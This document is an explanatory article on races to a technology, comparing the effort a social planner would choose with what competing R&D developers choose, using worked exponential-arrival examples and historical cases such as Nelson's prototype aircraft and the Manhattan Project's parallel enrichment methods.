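# Efficient and equilibrium effort in races to a technology

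## What is a race to a technology, and who is the planner?

A race to a technology is a contest in which several developers work towards the same breakthrough and the first to reach it takes a prize. The textbook case is the patent race, in which two or more firms look for the same invention. The law gives the first finder an exclusive right to it, and the losers get nothing for the money they spent. The developers' spending affects both how soon the breakthrough comes and who makes it. A firm that considers only its own prize will not necessarily spend the amount that would be best for everyone together. Economists have tried since the 1960s to work out whether firms in such races spend too much or too little, and by how much.

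Individuals and teams working independently often make much the same discovery, as Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) note in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". They occur partly because much of the knowledge behind the next advance is public, so laboratories that read the same papers are likely to see the same opportunity at about the same time.

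### Too much effort, or too little?

One might expect races to be wasteful. Rivals repeat one another's work and hurry, because each gains from being first, while the rest of society gains only from having the invention soon. The economist Yoram Barzel made an early form of this argument in a 1968 essay on the timing of innovations. According to Kitch, in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, Barzel likened technological information to fisheries and oil pools, which people use up too fast when whoever comes first may take what is there. A fisherman who leaves a fish to grow may lose it to another fisherman, and a firm that waits until an invention is cheaper to develop may lose it to a rival. Barzel suggested granting or auctioning exclusive rights to develop a technology, so that the owner could wait without that risk.

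Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, expected the opposite, that private firms would do less research than is ideal. Research is risky, and nobody can sensibly insure it, because an insured firm would have less reason to succeed. It also produces information, which others can use without paying. Arrow works through the case of an invention that lowers the unit cost of a good in a competitive industry, where the inventor charges producers a royalty. If the saving is small, the inventor sets the royalty equal to the whole saving, so the price doesn't change and the inventor collects the entire benefit. If the saving is large, the most profitable royalty is less than the saving, so the price falls and part of the benefit goes to buyers instead of the inventor. Arrow tentatively concluded that there is a bias against major inventions.

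Some figures support Arrow's side. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) cites case studies of 17 industrial innovations, published by Mansfield and colleagues in 1977, in which the median return was 56% to society and 25% to the innovating firm. But these are returns on whole projects, and the right amount of effort depends on the value of a little more speed. Arrow's inventor also has no rival who might invent the technology first. Arrow and Barzel could therefore both be right about the force each described, and the net result would still be uncertain.

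To weigh the two forces together, economists needed models in which several developers respond to one another. Scherer (1967), in *Research and Development Resource Allocation Under Rivalry*, analysed competition between two firms, then among more, and discussed welfare. Kamien and Schwartz (1974), in *Risky R&D with Rivalry*, worked out how one firm should spread its spending over time, but treated rivals' behaviour as a source of uncertainty rather than a choice. In Loury's (1979) *Market Structure and Innovation*, every firm chooses a research budget, which it commits in full at the start, and the date of discovery is random. Lee and Wilde (1980) reformulated Loury's model by adding a running cost that stops as soon as any firm succeeds, which reverses some of his conclusions. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their effort over time. More recently, Klein,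 Marlats and Menager (2026) compared equilibrium investment with the social optimum in a race where the results of research arrive with a lag.

### Effort, waiting and cost

Effort, written x, is what a developer puts into the race per unit of time, such as researchers or computing power. More effort means a higher arrival rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the developer makes the breakthrough, given that nobody has yet. For simplicity, we choose the unit of effort so that the arrival rate equals x. A developer with x = 0.5 has an arrival rate of 0.5 a year, or a chance of about 0.14% on any given day. If it works alone, its chance over a year is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%, and its average wait is 1/x, or two years.

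A constant arrival rate produces an exponential waiting time, so the chance of success by date t is 1 − e^(−xt). This waiting time is memoryless, meaning that past failure doesn't change the chance of future success. If the developer has worked at x = 0.5 for ten years without result, its chance of success in the coming year is still 39%, and its average remaining wait is still two years. Reinganum pictures developers accumulating knowledge without anyone knowing how much the breakthrough needs. After any run of failures, the next piece of knowledge is as likely to complete the breakthrough as the first piece was.

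The exponential assumption, under which past effort does not affect the current chance of discovery, fits a blind search much better than a construction project with milestones. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, even remarks that models with this property are not strictly models of races, since in a race past effort counts. It does count in other models, such as the one in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, where a firm's chance of discovery depends on the total time it has spent on research. The exponential assumption makes a model simpler because, until someone succeeds, the situation at every date is the same as at the start.

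With two developers the arrival rates add up, provided that the developers' luck is independent. If both work at 0.5, the combined rate is 1 a year and the average wait falls from two years to one. Developer 1 wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Economists call a formula that turns efforts into chances of winning a contest success function. Parallel work is never pure duplication here, because the second developer brings the expected date forward. Two laboratories that follow the same lead would tend to succeed or fail together, so the second would add less. Vickers therefore treats independence as an assumption to relax, and says that most of the literature adopts it for convenience.

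Effort costs c(x) a year, and economists usually take this cost to be convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. This is a reasonable assumption for research. A laboratory hires the people best suited to the problem first and less suitable people as it grows, and a larger team spends more of its time on coordination. A team in a hurry also makes less use of early results. Arrow described research as a sequence of decisions, starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as results come in. A hurried team has to run many of those studies at once, including some that the first results would have shown to be pointless.

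None of these reasons rests on measurement, and convexity is also assumed partly for a mathematical reason. Vickers allows the cost of an extra unit of effort to fall at first, as when a laboratory is too small to use its equipment fully, but requires that it eventually rise without limit. Otherwise a developer might have no best level of effort. A convenient special case is c(x) = x²/2. Effort of 0.5 then costs 0.125 a year and effort of 1 costs 0.5, so doubling the effort quadruples the cost.

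Discounting makes it worthwhile to spend more on a faster search, because gains are worth less the later they arrive. At a discount rate r of 0.1 a year, a gain of 1 is worth about 0.90 today if it arrives in one year and about 0.37 if it arrives in ten. Without discounting, only a competitor in the race would have a reason to prefer a faster, more expensive search to a slower, cheaper one.

### The planner and the cartel

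A breakthrough has a social value, W, and a private prize, v. The social value is its total worth to everyone: the winner's profits, the benefits to users and the help it gives to later research, minus the losses of anyone it displaces. The private prize is what the winner gains. Arrow's large invention has a W above v, but v can also exceed W. Doraszelski gives the example of firms that build fences of patents around an invention or amass large patent portfolios to keep competitors out. When a race only transfers something from one party to another, W may be close to zero while v is large.

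The planner is an imagined decision-maker who sets every developer's effort to maximise total discounted value minus total cost. The effort the planner would choose is called the efficient effort. Economists use it as a benchmark for actual effort, without proposing that anyone should run research centrally. Arrow did argue that government or some other body outside the profit system should finance invention, but he warned that such a body would struggle to decide how much to spend and to ensure that researchers spent it well, problems that the planner by definition does not have.

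The planner knows the cost of effort, the arrival rate that each level of effort produces, the social value and the discount rate, and it sees immediately when a developer succeeds. It does not know in advance when success will come or which developer will achieve it. It faces the same luck and rising costs as the developers, and the only thing it can do differently is choose their efforts jointly.

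A cartel also chooses efforts jointly, but it maximises the developers' combined profit and ignores the effects on everyone else. Doraszelski shows that the cartel's problem has the same mathematical form as the planner's, with the developers' total reward in place of social value. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that users gain a further 1. The breakthrough is then worth 1 to the cartel and 2 to the planner, so the cartel goes more slowly. If patent fences push the social value W below the developers' reward v, the cartel goes too fast. The two choose the same efforts only when the developers' total reward equals what society gains. Merging all the rivals would therefore end the rivalry, but it would not in general produce efficient effort.

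### What rivals do when each decides alone

Without a planner or a cartel, each developer chooses for itself, and its best choice depends on what the others do. Economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each developer, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. The effort in such a set is the equilibrium effort. The effort gap is equilibrium effort minus efficient effort, so it is positive when developers put in too much effort.

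A race takes time, so a developer chooses a plan rather than a single number, and some plans contain threats that nobody would carry out. For example, a developer might threaten to ruin itself with a vast research programme if its rival ever speeds up. To rule out such threats, economists often require more than a Nash equilibrium. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each plan depends only on the current state of the race, such as how far each developer has come, and must be the best reply to the others' plans from every possible state, including those that nobody expects to reach. This excludes the threat of a ruinous programme, because carrying it out would hurt the developer itself.

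Reinganum allowed similar plans, which could depend on the date and on how much knowledge each firm had accumulated. In equilibrium, effort did not depend on accumulated knowledge, because the exponential waiting time is memoryless, but it did rise over time. Vickers traced the rise to Reinganum's discounting the costs but not the prize, and to the race having a final date. If both costs and prize are discounted and the final date is moved to infinity, effort is constant and the model gives the same answer as Lee and Wilde's simpler one. The only remaining state is "nobody has succeeded yet", so a single number describes a developer's whole plan.

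### The running example

The simplest race with all these ingredients has two developers and makes the following assumptions. Doraszelski studies a race of the same form.

| Ingredient | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Developers | two, identical |
| Arrival rate | equal to effort x, with independent luck |
| Cost | x²/2 a year for each developer, until either succeeds |
| Social value W | 1 |
| Private prize v | 1 for the winner, nothing for the loser |
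| Discount rate r | 0.1 a year |

Suppose that the developers hold their efforts constant at x₁ and x₂. In each year that the race is still open, developer 1 expects a gain of x₁v and pays x₁²/2. This stream ends when either developer succeeds, which happens at rate x₁ + x₂, and it loses value at rate r through discounting. The total that developer 1 expects is therefore

U₁ = (x₁v − x₁²/2) / (r + x₁ + x₂),

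and the planner's total, which counts the breakthrough whoever makes it, is

V = ((x₁ + x₂)W − x₁²/2 − x₂²/2) / (r + x₁ + x₂).

These are continuation values, the expected value of still being in the race. Since the likely remaining wait does not depend on how long the race has already lasted, they are the same on the first day as after ten fruitless years.

Suppose both developers choose an effort of 0.5, picked only as an illustration. By the formulas, each expects 0.341, for a total of 0.682. This is not an equilibrium, because developer 1 can raise its expected value to 0.350 by moving to 0.6 while its rival stays at 0.5. Developer 1 gains about 0.009, but the rival loses about 0.028, which leaves the rival with 0.313 and reduces the total to 0.663. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of a developer's gain from speed that is only a rival's loss. The planner has to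 count that loss, but developer 1 has no reason to.

Arrow's worry does not apply to this example, because the prize equals the whole social value, the loser gets nothing from imitation, and nobody outside the race gains or loses. A cartel of the two developers would therefore choose exactly what the planner would, so any gap between equilibrium and efficient effort must come from rivalry alone.

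## How much effort would a planner choose, and why in equal shares?

The planner wants the pair of efforts that makes V, the total expected value of the race, as large as possible. The formula for V divides the yearly expected gain by r + x₁ + x₂. Multiplying both sides by that denominator and rearranging gives a version that is easier to interpret:

rV = x₁(W − V) + x₂(W − V) − c(x₁) − c(x₂).

Doraszelski explains an equation of this kind by treating the race as an asset. An owner who sold the race for V and put the money in a bank would earn rV a year in interest. Keeping the race has to earn the same amount, which is the expected yearly gain from a breakthrough minus the running cost. A breakthrough replaces a race worth V with a finished technology worth W, so the gain is W − V, and it arrives at the combined rate x₁ + x₂.

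### Marginal cost equals W − V

Suppose that developer 1 works slightly harder for one day. The extra effort makes a breakthrough on that day slightly more likely, and a breakthrough is worth W − V. It also costs something. Economists call the cost of one more unit of effort the marginal cost and write it c′(x). If c′(x₁) is below W − V, the extra effort is worth making, and if it is above, the developer should do less. The planner therefore chooses efforts such that

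c′(x₁) = c′(x₂) = W − V.

Calculus gives the same condition. The derivative of V with respect to x₁ is (W − V − c′(x₁)) / (r + x₁ + x₂), which is zero exactly when c′(x₁) = W − V.

A planner who set marginal cost equal to W, the full value of the breakthrough, would choose far too much effort. If the breakthrough doesn't come today, the race is still open and the technology will probably arrive before long anyway, so extra effort mostly just brings it forward. In the running example, marginal cost is simply x, so this planner would have both developers work at an effort of 1. They would succeed after half a year on average, but they would spend 1 a year between them, and the race would be worth only 0.476.

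The correct condition is x = 1 − V for each developer. Putting it into the equation for rV gives x² + 0.1x − 0.1 = 0, and the positive solution is x = 0.270. The race is then worth 0.730, compared with 0.682 at the effort of 0.5 tried earlier. These figures satisfy the asset equation, because the expected gain of 0.540 × 0.270, or 0.146 a year, minus the running cost of 0.073 leaves 0.073, which is 10% of 0.730.

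The same steps work for any number n of identical developers with this cost function. Each should make an effort of

x = (−r + √(r² + 2nrW)) / n.

| Developers | Effort of each | Total effort | Average wait, years | Total cost a year | Value of the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 2.79 | 0.064 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 0.270 | 0.540 | 1.85 | 0.073 | 0.730 |
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.681 | 1.47 | 0.077 | 0.773 |

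When a developer joins, total effort rises but each developer does less. Each does less because the race is worth more with more developers in it, so there is less to gain by ending it today rather than later.

The value of the breakthrough affects effort in a similar way. If W doubles to 2, efficient effort rises only from 0.270 to 0.400, because V also rises, to 1.6. Impatience strongly raises efficient effort, from 0.200 per developer at a discount rate of 0.05 to 0.358 at a rate of 0.2. Efficient effort approaches zero as the discount rate does.

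Doraszelski solves a case with a prize of about 0.23 and a discount rate of 0.05. Two firms that maximise their joint value each make an effort of 0.0853, and the race is worth 0.1455 to them together. Each firm's effort and the joint value add up to the prize, as they should when marginal cost equals effort.

### Why effort stays constant

So far the planner has chosen one level of effort for each developer and kept to it. With a memoryless arrival rate, the planner can't do better by starting fast and slowing down after disappointments, or by starting slowly and speeding up later. As long as the race continues, the developers' prospects are the same as on the first day, and the money already spent can't be recovered. The best plan for the rest of the race is therefore the same as the best plan for a new race, so the planner keeps effort constant.

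Convex costs also make it wasteful to vary effort over time without a reason. Suppose both developers alternated between idle months and months at 0.540. Their average effort would still be 0.270, but they would spend twice as much, because each busy month would cost four times as much as a month of steady work and half the months would be busy.

A deadline changes the result even if every attempt is independent of the ones before. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes a calculation in which each research project has a 5% chance of success and the planner wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and finally 17. An early success saves the cost of all later projects, so the planner leaves many of them until late. As the deadline approaches, fewer periods remain for postponed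 projects. Modest departures from this schedule add little to the cost. The running example has no deadline, so the planner never has a reason to speed up.

### Why equal shares are cheapest

In the example, both developers make the same effort. This follows from the condition c′(x₁) = c′(x₂), but we can also prove it without knowing how much total effort is best. For any total X, every division between the developers gives the same expected date of discovery, because their arrival rates add. The planner doesn't care who makes the breakthrough, so the best division is the one with the lowest total cost.

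Suppose developer 1 works at 0.40 and developer 2 at 0.14, for a total of 0.54. Their marginal costs are also 0.40 and 0.14, so moving a small unit of effort from developer 1 to developer 2 saves more than it costs. Moving 0.05 reduces the total running cost from 0.090 to 0.079 a year, and equal shares reduce it to 0.073. With any convex cost, the busier of two identical developers has the higher marginal cost, so the planner can save money by making unequal shares more equal.

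Jensen's inequality, a general property of convex functions, gives the result in one step. For any convex cost, the average of two costs is at least as large as the cost of the average:

(c(x₁) + c(x₂)) / 2 ≥ c((x₁ + x₂) / 2).

Multiplying both sides by two shows that no division of total effort costs less than equal shares. The same inequality holds for averages over any number of developers. If the cost is strictly convex, meaning that marginal cost rises everywhere, equal shares are the only division that minimizes cost. *Incentives for Collective Innovation* (Curello, 2023) uses the same two assumptions, convex cost and an arrival rate proportional to effort, to conclude that identical agents should work equally hard.

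With the example's cost function, an unequal division adds (x₁ − x₂)²/4 to the cost, so small differences hardly matter. Efforts of 0.30 and 0.24 cost only about 0.001 a year more than equal shares. But if one developer does everything, the running cost doubles from 0.073 to 0.146, and the value of the race falls from 0.730 to 0.616. A planner with only one developer would do better to reduce effort to 0.358, but the race would still be worth only 0.642.

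### When costs have a different form

If costs are linear, so that each unit of effort costs the same as the last, moving effort between developers doesn't change the total cost. Suppose a unit of effort costs 0.5 a year. Two developers exerting 0.27 units each and one developer exerting 0.54 units both cost a total of 0.27 a year, so the planner has no reason to prefer either.

If costs are linear rather than convex, the planner also has no reason to limit total effort. Ten times the effort costs ten times as much per year, but on average the work lasts only a tenth as long, so the expected cost before discounting is the same and the breakthrough comes sooner. The race is worth 0.42 at a total effort of 0.54 and 0.49 at 5.4, and its value keeps rising towards 0.5 as effort grows without limit. In practice the developers would run out of researchers or equipment, so the planner would have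 each of them work at full capacity.

The example also leaves out the cost of setting up a laboratory. Without that cost, the planner would always want another developer. The race would be worth 0.868 with ten developers and 0.956 with a hundred, each working at a very low level. In practice, a hundred nearly idle laboratories would be wasteful, since each would need a building, instruments and a director. Lee and Wilde include a fixed cost for each firm, paid at the start, which leads the planner to choose fewer, larger laboratories. If this cost is 0.05 in the running example, a second developer is worth setting up because it adds 0.088 to the value of the race, but a third is not because it adds only 0.043. If the fixed cost is 0.1, the planner should set up only one laboratory and have it work at 0.358.

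Overhead that continues throughout the race raises efficient effort, from 0.270 to 0.327 if each of the two laboratories costs an extra 0.02 a year however hard it works. The overhead isn't part of marginal cost, but it makes an unfinished race less valuable, so the planner gains more by finishing it. According to Scherer, General Bernard Schriever, who headed the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Scherer took this to be a point about overhead, which can make a very slow project both late and expensive. Such a project is below the range of speeds where finishing sooner costs more.

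Small laboratories may also be less productive for each dollar they spend. Loury allows for increasing returns at first, so that doubling a small budget more than doubles the arrival rate. Returns diminish once the laboratory is large enough, and the efficient size is the one with the highest arrival rate per dollar. Suppose a laboratory spending 1 has an arrival rate of 0.1, one spending 2 has 0.3 and one spending 3 has 0.36. A planner with a budget of 2 should fund one laboratory, since dividing the money equally between two would reduce the combined rate from 0.3 to 0.2. With a budget of 4, two laboratories of equal size are best, at a combined rate of 0.6. Equal shares are still efficient among the laboratories that operate, but the planner first has to choose how many to fund.

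### When developers differ or overlap

If one developer is more productive, equal effort is no longer efficient. Suppose each unit of developer 1's effort adds 2 to the arrival rate, while each unit of developer 2's adds 1. The planner should now equalise marginal cost per unit of arrival rate, so developer 1 should exert twice as much effort, 0.362 against 0.181. Because its effort is also twice as productive, developer 1 has an 80% chance of being the one to succeed. The race is worth 0.819.

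The planner keeps a developer with lastingly lower ability working because its first bit of effort costs almost nothing. If even that first bit were expensive, the planner might close the laboratory. In some races the planner might also assign more effort to a developer because it is ahead, but nobody is ever ahead in a memoryless race.

Arrival rates add up only if the developers don't repeat each other's work. If two developers follow exactly the same lead, they find only what the one making more effort would have found alone, so the planner should fund just one of them. For an intermediate case, suppose that half of the smaller effort duplicates work in the larger, so that the combined arrival rate is the larger effort plus half the smaller. The efficient efforts are then 0.328 and 0.164, and the race is worth 0.672. The developers are identical, so it doesn't matter which of them does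 more, but one should, because each unit of the smaller effort adds only half as much to the arrival rate as a unit of the larger.

The planner can reduce this overlap by giving the laboratories different approaches. Dasgupta and Maskin study a choice between similar and dissimilar projects, each of which either succeeds or fails. If both projects have a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

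p + d·p(1 − p),

where d is 0 when the projects always succeed or fail together and 1 when their luck is independent. In their model the most promising projects are close together, so the planner has to accept a lower p to get a higher d. This can be worthwhile. Two copies of a project with a 50% chance of success have, together, a 50% chance. Two partly different projects with a 40% chance each and d = 0.5 have a 52% chance of producing at least one success, although each is less promising by itself.

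Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that parallel research is not necessarily wasteful. They make an exception for cases where the advantages of a single large project outweigh those of diversity. They also note that the outcomes of two projects can be negatively correlated. If exactly one of two methods can work and nobody knows which, then if one fails, the other will succeed, so trying both is even better than trying two independent projects.

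### Parallel paths to one aircraft

One reason to use several developers, as in the running example, is that rising costs make it expensive for one to do all the work. Another is that nobody knows at the start which approach is best. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, the economist Richard Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, there is considerable uncertainty about the best approach, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

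Nelson's 1961 article on the subject, which Scherer summarises, illustrates this with a fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design proves to be a good one, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to complete. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then complete the best. The expected results follow from these assumptions:

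| Prototypes | Expected cost, $ million | Expected time, months | Cost plus $1 million for each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

The second prototype saves both time and money. It reduces the chance of completing a bad design from 60% to 36%. Completing a bad design costs an extra $50 million, so the second prototype saves $12 million on average, which is more than its price. The third saves only $7.2 million, but it also brings the aircraft forward by about four months. If a month is worth $1 million to the Air Force, as Nelson assumed, the third is worth building and the fourth is not.

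Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another, with the Air Force building one prototype and starting again if the design was bad. With at most three attempts, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. If delay costs $1 million a month, this is worse than building three prototypes together. It beats every parallel plan only if delay costs less than about half a million dollars a month. Scherer also argues that the cost of delay should be measured by the benefits users miss while they wait, so a more valuable technology justifies more parallel work. The planner's condition in the running example likewise implies that efficient effort rises with W.

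Nelson's prototypes are useful because they provide information before the expensive part of the work begins. The developers in the running example learn nothing from failure. If they did, constant effort would no longer be best. Francetich (2015), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, studies a decision-maker with two projects, exactly one of which can succeed. A long run of failures on one project makes the other look more promising, so working on either gives information about both. The planner then has to consider what each project is likely to reveal, as well as its chance of immediate success.

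According to Scherer, Nelson also used the argument to defend competition, writing that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". The aircraft example only partly supports this defense, because it shows that one planner may want several teams, but not that competing firms would choose the right number of projects or put the right amount of effort into them.

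### Several ways to make a bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb in the Second World War, used parallel paths on a very large scale. The bomb needed either uranium rich in the rare isotope uranium-235 or plutonium, and nobody had produced enough of either. The US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project 2010* (2010) describes four methods under consideration in May 1942. Three of the methods separated uranium isotopes, using gaseous diffusion, centrifuges or electromagnets, and the fourth made plutonium in a reactor. The responsible committee could not pick a front-runner, so it recommended taking all four as fast as possible to pilot plants and full production planning. Scherer, who counts five approaches, gives an expected cost of about $100 million for each.

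In November 1942 the planners cancelled one of the methods, the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing because of severe vibration. They took the other three to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. According to the Department of Energy, one committee had considered backing only the electromagnetic method, developed by Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, before James Conant, one of the government's leading science administrators, dissuaded it. Within weeks a new review ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. A planner who backed only the current favourite would have chosen a different method before and after that review.

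Gaseous diffusion then ran into trouble too, because its barrier needed millions of microscopic holes and was very hard to make. These difficulties and worries about deadlines gave another method, liquid thermal diffusion, a second chance in summer 1944, according to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. Builders started a plant in July, and it delivered its first product by the end of October.

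This history fits the reasons for parallel research better than equal shares. The methods differed in their prospects, each needed an enormous plant, and early results showed which ones had problems. These are all reasons to start with several approaches and then support them unequally. The planners also valued speed very highly because they feared that Germany was ahead. Both uranium and plutonium eventually produced working bombs, but this doesn't prove that the planners chose the right number of methods, since nobody can know how a smaller programme would have turned out.

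The uranium methods also turned out to complement each other. By 1945, according to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, material passed through three plants in turn at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 to as much as 0.9%, gaseous diffusion to as much as 23%, and the electromagnetic plant to as much as 90%. Progress at one plant made the next more productive, whereas in the running example a developer's work is worthless once another succeeds. A planner who compared the methods only as substitutes would therefore have undervalued funding them together.

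## How would a planner change the allocation as the race goes on?

In the running example the planner never changes its plan, because nothing changes until the race ends. Most research isn't like that. Laboratories reach intermediate results, lose confidence in an idea, wait for experiments to finish or run up against a deadline. Each of these changes how much a success would add, and the planner adjusts effort until marginal cost matches the gain again. (It might also slow down because fast progress is dangerous, but that requires a model with a disaster in it.)

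### When the breakthrough takes two steps

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, divide a race into two equally difficult stages, which we can think of as research and development. The first result has no value by itself, but nobody can start the second stage without it. Similarly, suppose each developer in the running example now needs two breakthroughs in sequence and can't use its rival's first result. The arrival rate for each step still equals effort, and the social value of 1 comes when either developer completes both steps.

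We can solve this by working backward from the end of the race. V(1,2) is the value of the race when one developer has one step left and the other has two. If both have one step left, the race is the same as the original example, so V(1,1) is 0.730 and each should make an effort of 0.270.

Now suppose that only one developer has the first result. If this leader succeeds again, the race is over and the planner gains W − V(1,2). If the laggard succeeds, the race becomes even and the planner gains only V(1,1) − V(1,2). Marginal cost equals effort in the example, so these two gains are also the efficient efforts. Putting them into the asset equation gives

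0.1 × V(1,2) = (1 − V(1,2))²/2 + (0.730 − V(1,2))²/2,

and the solution is V(1,2) = 0.649. At the start, a success by either developer turns a race worth V(2,2) into one worth 0.649. The same steps then give V(2,2) = 0.439.

| Situation | Efficient efforts | Total effort | Value of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has the first result | 0.210 each | 0.419 | 0.439 |
| One has it | leader 0.351, laggard 0.081 | 0.432 | 0.649 |
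| Both have it | 0.270 each | 0.540 | 0.730 |

After the first success, the planner hardly changes total effort but moves most of it to the leader, because an hour of work in the leader's laboratory might finish the technology, whereas an hour in the laggard's can at best produce something the leader already has.

Like a less able developer, the laggard keeps working because its first bit of effort costs almost nothing. It has a 19% chance of drawing level before the leader finishes, after which the two laboratories can share the final step. Closing the laggard's laboratory would reduce the value of the race only from 0.649 to 0.642, so an overhead of just 0.004 a year for keeping it open while it is behind would be enough to justify closing it. Equal effort would be worse than closing it, since even the best equal efforts, 0.248 each, give the race a value of 0.617.

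If the laggard draws level, the planner has the former leader slow down, from 0.351 to 0.270, because the other laboratory can now do part of the same work more cheaply. But in Grossman and Shapiro's model, rivals both speed up when the race becomes even.

Progress raises effort even when there is only one developer. With two steps to complete, a lone developer in the running example should work at 0.272 until the first success and at 0.358 after it. The prize is then nearer, so discounting reduces its value less. Grossman and Shapiro call this the pure progress effect and report that it always makes a single firm speed up in a programme of this kind if the discount rate is positive.

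*Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1986) also considers a project without luck, where the firm knows exactly how much progress it needs and how much each level of spending will produce. Effort should still rise as the project nears completion. With the cost function of the running example, the cheapest way to finish by any given date is to raise effort at the discount rate, about 10% a year, because later costs are discounted more.

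### Sharing the first result

Much of the waste in the two-step race arises because the laggard has to rediscover what the leader already knows. Suppose the planner can pass the first result on at no cost. As soon as either developer completes the first step, both have one step left, and the value of the race rises to 0.730 instead of 0.649. The developers are always in the same position, so equal effort is efficient throughout, at 0.225 each before the first result and 0.270 each after it. Sharing the result raises the value at the start from 0.439 to 0.505 and cuts the average time to a finished technology from 5.0 years to 4.1.

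Grossman and Shapiro also examine an intermediate patent, which gives the first developer to complete stage one the exclusive right to continue. In the example, this amounts to closing the laggard's laboratory. The planner's payoff is only 0.007 lower than when the laggard carries on alone, but 0.088 lower than under sharing.

The leader could also share its first-step result voluntarily, by selling the laggard a licence. This saves the laggard the cost of the first step and keeps a second laboratory in use, but it also makes the leader face an equal competitor. Grossman and Shapiro therefore find that licensing can raise or lower the firms' joint profit. In their simulations, it was most attractive when the discount rate was high or marginal cost rose steeply, since a second laboratory then saves the most. A joint venture for the first stage could similarly reduce joint profit when fixed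 costs were large or the prize was small, in cases where the laggard would otherwise have dropped out. Sharing does not have this drawback for the planner, because it also controls effort in the second stage.

In Grossman and Shapiro's model, each firm can see how far its rival has come, but firms that can hide a success may do so. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) studies a two-stage race in which disclosing the first result lets both firms start on the second stage. A firm that solves the first stage early discloses the solution, one that solves it later keeps it secret, and one that still has no solution by a certain date leaves the race. A planner would want late solutions disclosed too, as long as the second stage was still worth attempting.

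### Doubt about whether the technology is possible

So far everyone has known that the technology is possible and that its arrival depends only on effort and luck. Suppose instead that it may be impossible. Let p be the probability the planner assigns to the technology being possible. If it is possible, arrival rates are the same as before.

Failure is now evidence. If the technology is impossible, failure is certain, and if it is possible, failure becomes less and less likely as effort accumulates. Let X be the total effort of both developers so far, so that two developers working at 0.25 for four years make X = 2. The chance of no success is e^(−X) if the technology is possible and 1 if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

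p = p₀e^(−X) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^(−X)),

where p₀ is the belief at the start. Each unit of effort divides the odds in favour by e, or about 2.7. A planner who starts at 0.9, which is odds of nine to one, reaches even odds after 2.2 units of fruitless effort.

Extra effort can pay off only if the technology is possible, so the planner multiplies the gain by p. The condition for efficient effort becomes

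c′(x) = p(W − V₊),

where V₊ is what the planner's current plan would be worth if the technology were in fact possible. At a belief of 0.5 in the running example V₊ is 0.662, so each developer should make an effort of 0.5 × 0.338, or 0.169. Starting from a belief of 0.9, the efficient plan runs as follows.

| Years without success | Belief | Effort of each | Value of the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.625 |
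| 2.3 | 0.75 | 0.221 | 0.488 |
| 5.1 | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.286 |
| 9.2 | 0.25 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| 16.3 | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.031 |

In Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, competing firms also become more pessimistic as failures accumulate, because they don't know how easy the innovation is. They cut their spending and may leave the race.

The planner in the running example never stops completely, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. It would stop if every unit of effort cost the same. Suppose a unit costs 0.5 a year and each developer can exert at most 1 unit of effort. The planner should give up when the expected gain from a unit of effort, p × W, falls to the cost of that unit. There is no V₊ to subtract, because a race that is about to end has no continuation value. With W = 1, the planner stops at a belief of 0.5. Until then it has both developers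 work at full capacity, which takes the belief from 0.9 to 0.5 in 1.1 years. If the technology is possible, there is a one in nine chance that the planner abandons it.

*Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2024) proves that, for any number of identical researchers with a constant cost of effort, the efficient plan is for all of them to work at full capacity until the belief reaches a threshold, and then for all to stop. The threshold is lower when a breakthrough brings lasting benefits as well as an immediate reward.

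Those lasting benefits can make a planner extremely persistent. In Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, several players divide their resources between a safe option and a risky one that may be worthless. One of their illustrations is a group of health authorities, each deciding how many patients should get an established drug and how many a new one. The first success with the new drug proves that it works, and every authority can then use it from that day on. If the N authorities cooperate, they should give up on the new drug when their belief in it falls to

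p* = rs / ((r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs),

where s is the yearly benefit of the old drug, g is the average yearly benefit of the new one if it works, λ is the rate at which a working drug produces successes and r is the discount rate.

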